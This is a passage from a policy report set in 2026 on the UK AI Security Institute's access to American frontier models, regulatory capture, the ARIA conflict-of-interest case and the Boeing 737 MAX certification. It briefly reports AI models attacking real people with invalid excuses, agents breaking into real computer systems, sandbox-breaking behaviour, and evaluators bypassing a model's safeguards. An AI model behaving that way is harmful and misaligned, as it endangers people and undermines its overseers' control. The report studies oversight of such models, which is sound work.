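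AISI also lost less than the headlines suggested, because it could have tested the same underlying model as a customer once Fable 5.1 went on general sale. But Fable's filters block many cyber and biology tasks, whereas the developers' cyber filters had been off in AISI's July tests. AISI lost the chance to test early, and until it got Mythos, it probably could not measure the most dangerous skills at all.

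Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left AISI out. A request from Washington fits the facts better than retaliation, especially given what happened next. AISI had published its account of Mythos 5's attacks on real people less than a month before the restriction. Retaliation for that seems unlikely, because the restriction applied to every organisation outside the United States and Anthropic kept working with AISI on the investigation of the attacks, which AISI published in October.

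### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* records that Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both unnamed. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company would comment and that the White House did not answer reporters' questions. Officials from both governments therefore gave the same account, but no text of the request is public. ITPro understood the request to cover the models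 that the companies had launched two days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, though neither company had confirmed this. ITPro also described the move as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

The senior US official said Washington wanted to review each model and make sure American systems were secure before partners received it. This is a sensible aim for a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Every additional copy or account gives spies and thieves another target, and a government that gets the model first can repair its own systems before others can use the model to attack them. The request came during a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems, including an Australian government website.

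The request only set an order for testing, but waiting could leave AISI with too little time to test a model before its release. If the US review took the full 30 days in the executive order and the developer released the model the next day, AISI would have almost no time unless the developer delayed the launch. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so even a short delay could have used up all of that time.

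The official also said that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with AISI's earlier access, since it had tested Fable 5 in the same weeks as the US government and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only that month. The US may have finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or officials may have been describing a new practice as an old one. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, called it a change of policy.

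After the Mythos 5.1 decision, British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to stay in step with the Trump administration. They worried about national security and about the damage to Britain's economy if its companies got the best models later than American ones did. The events of that autumn do not show whether the motive was security or protectionism. A protectionist policy would continue after the security reviewers had finished, but this policy did not last long enough for anyone to tell. The two motives can also coexist, since a government that secures its own systems first gives its own companies a head start.

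The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. His government played down the report in public and said it was working closely with Washington and both companies.

### The October reversal and the November models

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Reuters version in The Straits Times, reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. The evidence for the reversal at that point therefore came almost entirely from British sources.

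The next day Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed on the record that AISI was testing the latest models, and said he was "very confident" that talks with the US would let it continue. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a weak example because the September request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so he could announce that Britain had access without explaining what had changed.

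Narayan was more candid about how long access would last, warning about being "reliant on someone else's technology". He probably could not call the access secure, as would normally be expected of a minister announcing a diplomatic success, because the same administration had imposed and lifted two restrictions in four months.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November provided better evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), AISI, METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested the model underlying both before release. AISI had thus regained early access to the line of models it had missed in September. Organisations could also apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two recently expanded vetting programmes, as described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos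 5.2* (2026).

It is not publicly clear whether AISI also tested that month's other leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, before their release. OpenAI's case matters more because the September request named the company. It is also unclear how long AISI had to test Anthropic's model, or whether American testers finished before the British began.

### Two separate ways to lose access

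A voluntary agreement between a government and a developer can fail because the developer changes its mind, or because the developer's home government objects even if both parties want to continue. Better wording can remove only part of the second risk, because the home government is not a party to the agreement.

The two American interventions differed in legal force. The June directive was an order, and Anthropic could not have kept a promise to AISI without disobeying it. A binding contract with Britain would hardly have helped, since no company can safely promise to break its own country's export law. The September request had no known legal force, so a company with a binding duty to AISI could at least have told the White House that it was not free to agree. The published memorandums impose no such duty, and the companies had only their goodwill towards Britain to weigh against their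 need for good relations with Washington.

enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, says OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the White House. Anthropic was especially vulnerable to pressure because the Department of War had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026. It was the first American company to receive that designation, and the two were still fighting over it in court. RUSI argued that a company in this position has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request, and that a shared industry standard on access would make political pressure easier to resist. It also took the June directive as a reminder that a government can command what companies now offer voluntarily.

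Agreements with several developers protect a government well if one developer withholds a model, but poorly if the developers' shared home government blocks them all. Suppose a government has agreements with five developers, and each has an independent 10% chance of withholding its next model. The chance that all five do so is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the five share a home government that has a 10% chance of blocking them all, the chance of losing every model is at least 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why signing a sixth American company would do little to secure Britain's access. The block in September was partial, and AISI was testing a Google model within three weeks of the report.

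Britain could reduce the second risk only by dealing with the US government directly. The two countries' institutes already had an agreement to work together, but it did not prevent the September request. Under a firmer agreement, both institutes might receive a model on the same day, or the US review might end a set number of days before release. This would still work only if Washington were willing to honour it. Chatham House gave one reason it might be, arguing that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a cross-border crisis, and does nothing to prepare the US for one.

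In the June debate, several peers proposed developing a British model instead. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds. Such a model might keep public services running if American companies cut Britain off, and training it would teach British researchers a lot. But it would not help AISI assess Mythos or GPT-6, which people in Britain would presumably keep using.

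### What restored access?

It is not clear that Britain did anything to end the June ban. American customers had lost the models too, so the ban was unpopular in the United States. Prominent security experts argued in an open letter to the Commerce Department that the models' abilities were far from unique and that the ban put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Anthropic was also negotiating with the White House over how to assess the severity of flaws in models. Future restrictions that harm American companies will probably meet similar opposition. The September request harmed hardly anyone in the United States, so Britain had to do more of the arguing itself.

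The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Neither account reveals what Britain offered or threatened, if anything. There is no public sign that ministers threatened to keep untested models off the British market, and no law would have let AISI demand a model.

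AISI's usefulness was probably Britain's strongest argument. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If AISI finds a serious flaw before release, American users benefit too. Developers also benefit. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 against the June directive, it cited AISI's testing as evidence that the safeguards were strong. Such evidence helps a company only if others trust the evaluator, so AISI's technical credibility gave Anthropic a reason to want AISI back as an evaluator.

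The US government may also have had other reasons to change its mind. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters interpreted the reversal as part of a softer American attitude to international safety work. If that is right, Britain was trying to persuade an administration that was already softening its position, and the same arguments might fail with a less receptive one.

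The British government's longer-term answer is to make other countries depend on Britain in turn. In the June debate the minister spoke of building "leverage over key parts of the value chain", meaning technologies that others cannot do without. She cited a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip from British start-ups. This could eventually give Britain something to bargain with, but American developers will not depend on those chips for years, which is too late to have helped AISI when it needed Mythos 5.1 in September.

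### Did the episode weaken AISI?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". According to The Next Web, he argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes seeking early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

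The November test of Mythos 5.2 counts against the strong version of this view. But The Next Web wrote in September that withholding Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception only if AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. According to ITPro, Anthropic did not submit that model, Claude Opus 5.5, either. The exclusion had ended by November, but it was probably more than a single decision about one model. McBride's forecast covers two years, so two months of restored access can't refute it. His argument also raises the possibility that American officials will object more strongly as AISI's network becomes more influential.

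Other people's reactions suggest that they value AISI's work. CEPA reported in August that the institute was the only non-American body with access to the original Mythos in April to judge its safety. Its exclusion in September alarmed people in government and drew criticism from researchers abroad, which suggests that people relied on it. At home, its standing has, if anything, risen. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, citing a letter from AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

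Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and developers, and said it would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Much of this is Britain's praise for its own institute. It would be more persuasive evidence if another government acted on an AISI finding, or if a developer held back a model for AISI against the US government's preference.

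The episode made it less certain that AISI would have any result for the next dangerous model, although its staff were as skilled in September as in August and nothing had happened to cast doubt on their earlier results. This uncertainty matters a great deal to smaller countries that plan to rely on British testing. A government that had counted on AISI to judge Mythos 5.1 before release would have received no result, and it would have had no part in the talks that restored Britain's access.

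## Do these partnerships make public bodies serve the developers?

AISI's access to models depends largely on the goodwill of the companies it tests, which gives it a reason not to offend them. This creates a risk of what economists and lawyers call regulatory capture, in which a public body favours the interests of the industry it oversees over the public's. AISI is an unusual candidate for capture because it isn't a regulator and cannot grant licences or fix prices. But it could still help a developer by publishing a lenient report, keeping a fault private, or giving ministers advice that suits the company.

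### What theories of capture predict

The economist George Stigler's classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treats regulation as something an industry obtains through exchange. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors or fix prices, and the industry provides votes and resources such as campaign money in return. Industry tends to prevail over the public because a few firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of people share the cost and each loses too little to organise. If Stigler's account applied to a safety institute, the institute would soften its findings in return for access, investment or future jobs, and would be most lenient with the companies that gave it most. The theory also suggests caution when a developer asks for regulation, since an established firm can gain from rules that new rivals cannot afford to meet.

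Developers can capture a public body without giving it anything in return. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He thought this helped explain why American financial regulators had sincerely shared so many of the banks' beliefs before the 2008 crash. On this account, a safety institute would study the risks that developers' own safety teams worry about, use their methods, and dismiss the remedies they dismiss, without its staff feeling any pressure to do so.

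Wendy Wagner, who studies administrative law, described a third mechanism in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies have to consider all the material that interested parties submit about a proposed rule. Companies can afford to send vast technical submissions, but public-interest groups often cannot afford to read and answer them, so the agency hears mainly from industry. A safety institute without legal powers more often has too little information than too much, because it sees only what developers choose to show, but industry still has a large influence on what officials know. The institute's expertise would be largely limited to what developers had opened to it.

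Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which includes Kwak's essay. They thought scholars diagnosed capture too readily, since an industry may like a decision that is also good for the public. Carpenter therefore set a three-part standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation, so a weakly captured AISI could still be well worth having.

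The best-known study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts about the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academics, nine mentioned how companies manage information, and seven mentioned the industry's status. Wei and his co-authors recommended, among other things, that governments build their own technical expertise. So although a safety institute may be captured, it also helps protect against capture, because ministers without one would have to rely even more on what companies told them.

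According to the Society for Computers and Law, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture and thought the UK had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that the academics who remain often need corporate partnerships to get computing power. She argues that this influences which questions they ask.

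### The Clifford case

Matt Clifford wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and built much of the taskforce that became AISI. From 2022 he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it related to AI. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to keep chairing ARIA. In a post quoted in The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that determine AI's impact.

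ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had played no part in those dealings, which ARIA's executives had handled behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers.

Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal from certain decisions.

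Clifford decided on 6 September to step down and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah called the decision right but said that important questions remained (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee sent six questions to Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. Byrne asked whether the government would publish its assessments, and complained that the department had not told the committee about the resignation (Business and Trade Committee, 2026, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*).

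The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had known about the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August with the department's most senior civil servant. Under those safeguards, Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not let the company profit from what he learned at ARIA. McDonald had now agreed that Clifford could stay until 6 November under a longer list of conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic before then, Clifford could not use his position to help the company's fundraising or public profile, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald had also asked officials to look at strengthening the department's process for handling conflicts of interest.

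He did not say whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to resolve, and he summarised the assessment without publishing it. He left Onwurah's questions about AI safety for Narayan to answer. The new conditions also covered decisions that might help Anthropic indirectly by influencing the wider AI sector. Unless the August safeguards were broader than McDonald's summary of them, officials at first took too narrow a view of how the chair of a research funder could help an AI company.

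The case is weak evidence that Anthropic captured anyone. Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and ARIA does not test models. To meet Carpenter's standard, a critic would have to identify a decision that favoured Anthropic and harmed the public, and no such decision is publicly known. It is more worrying that officials approved the arrangement after having five weeks to consider it. Kwak's theory may explain this better than Stigler's. Other senior politicians had made similar moves, including Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI and later took paid work with Anthropic and Microsoft, so the arrangement may have looked fairly normal to officials.

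Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, made a more practical objection. He said that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later argues for caution, even if they acted properly in office.

### Safety work alongside commercial deals

The British memorandums combine a little safety research with longer plans for public services and data centres. Developers also bring investment to Britain, such as the $45 billion computing deal that Anthropic signed with the British firm Nscale in August 2026, according to The Next Web. These plans and investments are more likely to influence ministers than AISI researchers, because ministers may have to weigh a safety complaint against a company's next investment. They would not force a researcher to soften a finding.

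Access to models can have the same effect on ministers. In December 2026, the BBC asked Reynolds whether the law could force developers to allow independent testing, which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just suggested they must do. He answered that if it did, Britain might lose access to frontier models, which would be "counterproductive" (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

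The government had earlier told a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation, and that it would consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Its emphasis had changed by July 2025, when a member of Parliament asked whether AISI would get statutory powers and the minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

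This retreat from legislation is a better test of Carpenter's standard than the Clifford case, because the government's own earlier view can stand for the public interest and policy has clearly moved away from it. It is less clear whether policy moved towards what the industry wanted. Voluntary testing leaves developers in control of their releases, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published five principles for AI safety legislation. There is also no public evidence that a developer threatened to leave if Britain legislated, and the US government was at least as responsible as the companies for the interruptions of 2026.

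Dependence explains the retreat better than capture does. Ministers may be avoiding a law because they fear losing access they value, even though no company has asked them to avoid it. People whom the law would have made safer are left in much the same position as they would be under capture. But if Reynolds is right that access would end, his caution may serve the public better than a law that left AISI with nothing to test.

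### What the record shows about AISI

AISI's publications are the best evidence against capture. In October 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 made more invalid excuses for attacking real people than any other model it tested. Stigler's theory would predict gentler treatment of Anthropic, the first developer to sign a memorandum with Britain and one that has given AISI some of its deepest access.

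In an earlier case, in April, AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about six hours. OpenAI released the model, saying it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI had not been able to verify that the final version was safe, so the public had only OpenAI's word. AISI found an embarrassing weakness that became public, which suggests independence. But the testing ended before AISI could check the fix, as one would expect where the developer controls what an evaluator can see.

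Reports about what models can do are less useful as evidence of independence than findings about failed safeguards or misconduct, which are more likely to drive away a developer's customers. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated cyberattack. The test had taken five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The result was alarming for anyone who runs a computer network, but a company that sells AI to programmers might not mind a government body announcing how capable its models are.

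The pattern that Wagner's work suggests is easiest to see in AISI's record. AISI has learned a great deal about safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to, and much less about how companies train their models, which the companies reportedly keep secret. But developers have reasons for secrecy other than weakening oversight. Anthropic gave one in December, after Byrne asked to see the full version of METR's November report on AI's role in the company's research. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explained that the company had removed commercially sensitive details that could help its competitors advance, and would not share them with the committee. She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

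The evidence on whether evaluators come to share developers' outlook is mixed. When AISI gave its agents open internet access in July 2026, it was following common practice in frontier evaluations, the kind of unexamined habit that Kwak's theory predicts when evaluators and developers belong to the same professional community. But according to a column in Mint, AISI's staff say privately that they worry about new models, and many want the government to intervene more. Having worked for a developer evidently doesn't make people content with how developers behave. It may instead leave them with the outlook of the developers' safety teams, who have many of the same worries.

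The British government has been polite to its partners in public. After Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The statement doesn't show whether the government serves the developers, because a sensible government trying to regain access might also have made it.

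AISI was less attentive to Parliament. It kept Byrne's committee waiting for almost two months, then offered to meet during the autumn recess for party conferences, when members would be away. Byrne told the institute that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. The delay is poor evidence of capture, since AISI spent much of that summer dealing with its own security incident. But if AISI answers its partners every day and takes two months to answer a committee, its staff will hear far more about what developers want than what Parliament wants.

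### The removal of Collin Burns

The United States has had the opposite problem. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anonymous sources told the newspaper that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

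A department official said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026) that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided to move in a different direction. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. No official has confirmed on the record that Burns's work for Anthropic was the reason.

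If Burns's past job was the reason, the White House probably objected to Anthropic in particular. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. Under an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, officials would have checked whether Burns still held shares in either company and which decisions he should stay out of. The White House treated a past job as disqualifying, while British officials had thought they could manage a current one, which normally creates a more serious conflict because the person still has something to gain.

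When Burns was removed, CAISI lost a leader with inside knowledge of two major developers. Director Chris Fall resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The centre still had no permanent head in November. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because CAISI also has far less money than AISI, and the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. Transformer noted that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

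By November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry, though others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money. An industry can influence an evaluator indirectly, through the politicians who control it. But OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one large developer wanted a stronger evaluator than the government was providing.

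### Remedies and their limits

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they work for a company they dealt with in government. Former British ministers have to seek advice before taking such jobs. When Sunak applied to join Anthropic, the government's advisory committee considered his decisions in office and the information and influence he might offer the company (Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025)). The government had already announced that it would close the committee and strengthen enforcement of the rules (McFadden (2025), in *Letter from Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster on Propriety and ethics*). A waiting period after leaving office would not have dealt with Clifford's situation, because he meant to hold both posts at once, but a simple ban on doing so would have.

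Long waiting periods for researchers leaving AISI could do more harm than good, because fewer people would accept government pay if they could not work in their field afterwards. A better rule might require new recruits to sell any shares in developers and stay out of tests of their former employer's models for a year or two. AISI has enough staff to arrange this, but an institute with ten researchers might have nobody left to run the test.

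Testing agreements should give the institute the right to publish its findings. The institute might give the developer two weeks to point out errors and security risks, and then decide for itself what to release. The developer could not veto a report, but it could still respond to an unwelcome one by giving the institute less time with the next model. If governments also published the terms of their agreements, including terms of access, such retaliation would at least be easier to notice.

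Having several partners also helps. An institute with five can risk annoying one developer, because it would still have four others to study if that one ended the partnership. But all five may want some of the same things, such as keeping their training methods secret, and having more partners gives the institute no extra leverage on those.

Separating safety research from commercial deals would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. One team could negotiate with Anthropic over services for GOV.UK while another, in a different organisation, handled access for testing. Byrne's committee proposed a further separation in its report on AI safety, recommending a new regulator, distinct from AISI, with legal powers over developers, as the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains. AISI would provide the evidence, the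 regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. However, separate teams will help only up to a point if the same minister wants both a testing agreement and a data centre from a company. Separation can also be hard to verify, as MPs had no way of checking whether the ethical wall at ARIA worked.

Parliamentary scrutiny was effective in the Clifford case, where Onwurah's committee achieved in two days what the department had not done in five weeks. But MPs could act only because Clifford's job had become public, and they had less success with Anthropic, which declined to hand over the full METR report. One solution would be to let a few members read such material in confidence, as members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already do with secret intelligence, though everyone else would have to trust their judgment.

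### Telling capture from honest agreement

An institute that agrees with a developer may have given in to it, or both may have read the evidence correctly. Favourable reports do little to show which, because honest institutes and those captured by developers would both publish many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest institute would publish something damaging about 20% of the models it tests, and a captured one about 5%. One damaging report should then multiply a reader's odds that the institute is honest by four. A clean report should reduce those odds by only about a sixth, since honest institutes would publish one 80% of the time and captured ones 95% of the time, so about eight clean reports would cancel out one damaging report. A captured institute could also publish mild criticism to look independent, so the severity of a finding matters too.

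Comparing AISI's treatment of partners and other companies would reveal more. It would suggest favouritism if AISI were consistently harsher about developers that had no agreement with it, after allowing for real differences between their models, or if it changed its position after a new deal without new evidence. A log of the requests that developers had refused, and of how long AISI took to publish each finding, would let outsiders look for delay and retaliation. AISI could publish such a log without revealing anything dangerous. Evidence that a company intended to influence the institute would be harder to get, and would probably have to come from the company's internal documents or from former staff. According to Mint, AISI's employees work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so they may be unable to describe pressure even if they experienced it.

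The warnings of November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Burnham asked AISI's directors to publish the letter he cited to MPs (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). 10 Downing Street said his view that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement came from conversations with both AISI and the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute and the developers seemed to agree that the danger was increasing quickly.

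On cyberattacks, outsiders have good reason to think the agreement is honest, because AISI built its own tests and watched the models pass them. They have less evidence of this for AI that helps to build its successors, because the best data are inside the companies, and Anthropic has refused to show Parliament part of them. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise a United Nations panel for warning about developers' self-assessments and then relying heavily on developers' evidence without explaining how it corrects for this. AISI could avoid the same criticism by telling ministers whether each of its conclusions rests on its own tests or on company figures.

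## What happened in other industries where regulators relied on the firms they oversee?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power stations and medicines also oversee companies that know their products better than officials do. Nearly all of these regulators rely on expertise from those companies or from a larger country's regulator. Some have earned wide trust this way, while others missed dangers the company already knew about.

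### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every American airliner. Because its staff is limited, it lets manufacturers do part of the checking. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, a company such as Boeing sets up an internal unit of employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The company still pays these employees, whom the FAA called authorised representatives in the mid-2010s. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items and check new or safety-critical ones itself.

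In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner from the 1960s. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most pilots had not known the software existed.

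*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how this happened. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS and later delegated them too, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

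Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Four representatives knew of this. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them had. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

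The committee's staff called this regulatory capture. They had some good evidence, including two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, one over a rudder cable on the MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more weight on the FAA's lack of knowledge. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel thought that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the authority stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The panel believed the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it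 had been involved in certifying MCAS.

These explanations fit together, because two people cannot read everything a company writes about an airliner and must depend on the company to point out what is new. Boeing had a commercial reason not to. AISI has a similar problem, with about a hundred technical staff to cover all the developers. A few more engineers would have helped the FAA most if they had looked for what Boeing left out.

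The FAA's standards were also weak in places, so a manufacturer could follow them and still build a dangerous aircraft. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a malfunction within about four seconds. That figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the panel found no studies to support using it for ordinary flights.

### Accepting another country's certificate

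Most countries build no large airliners and normally rely on certification by a country that does. Australia, a typical case, can accept an imported aircraft type once it has been certified by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the authority of a recognised country, such as the United States, according to the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) page *Type acceptance certificate*. CASA's *Type Acceptance Certificates for Imported Aircraft* (2009) lists what the applicant must supply: proof of the foreign approval, details of any waivers, a technical data sheet and the flight manuals. These documents describe what the other country decided but contain little of the test data behind the decision. Accepting foreign certification spares Australia years of repeated work, but Australia's approval can only be as good as the original certification.

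Europe builds Airbus airliners and has its own certification engineers, but it too had come to rely on the FAA. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, told members of the European Parliament that an agreement with the US had gradually reduced his agency's role in projects the FAA approved. EASA wrote in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as new or critical when it first reviewed the MAX. Boeing's omission had therefore affected both the FAA and the authorities that relied on it.

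That trust broke down within three days of the Ethiopian crash on 10 March 2019. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March. The next day EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe, and by then the UK, Australia, Singapore and Indonesia had taken similar action, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019). *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World* (Palazzo and Whitley, 2019) described Britain and Australia as breaking with convention, because the FAA had for decades defined what was airworthy. The FAA said no other authority had given it data to justify a grounding. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, after seeing satellite data that suggested similarities between the crashes. Fortune (2019) called the data new but inconclusive. The United States grounded the MAX later that day.

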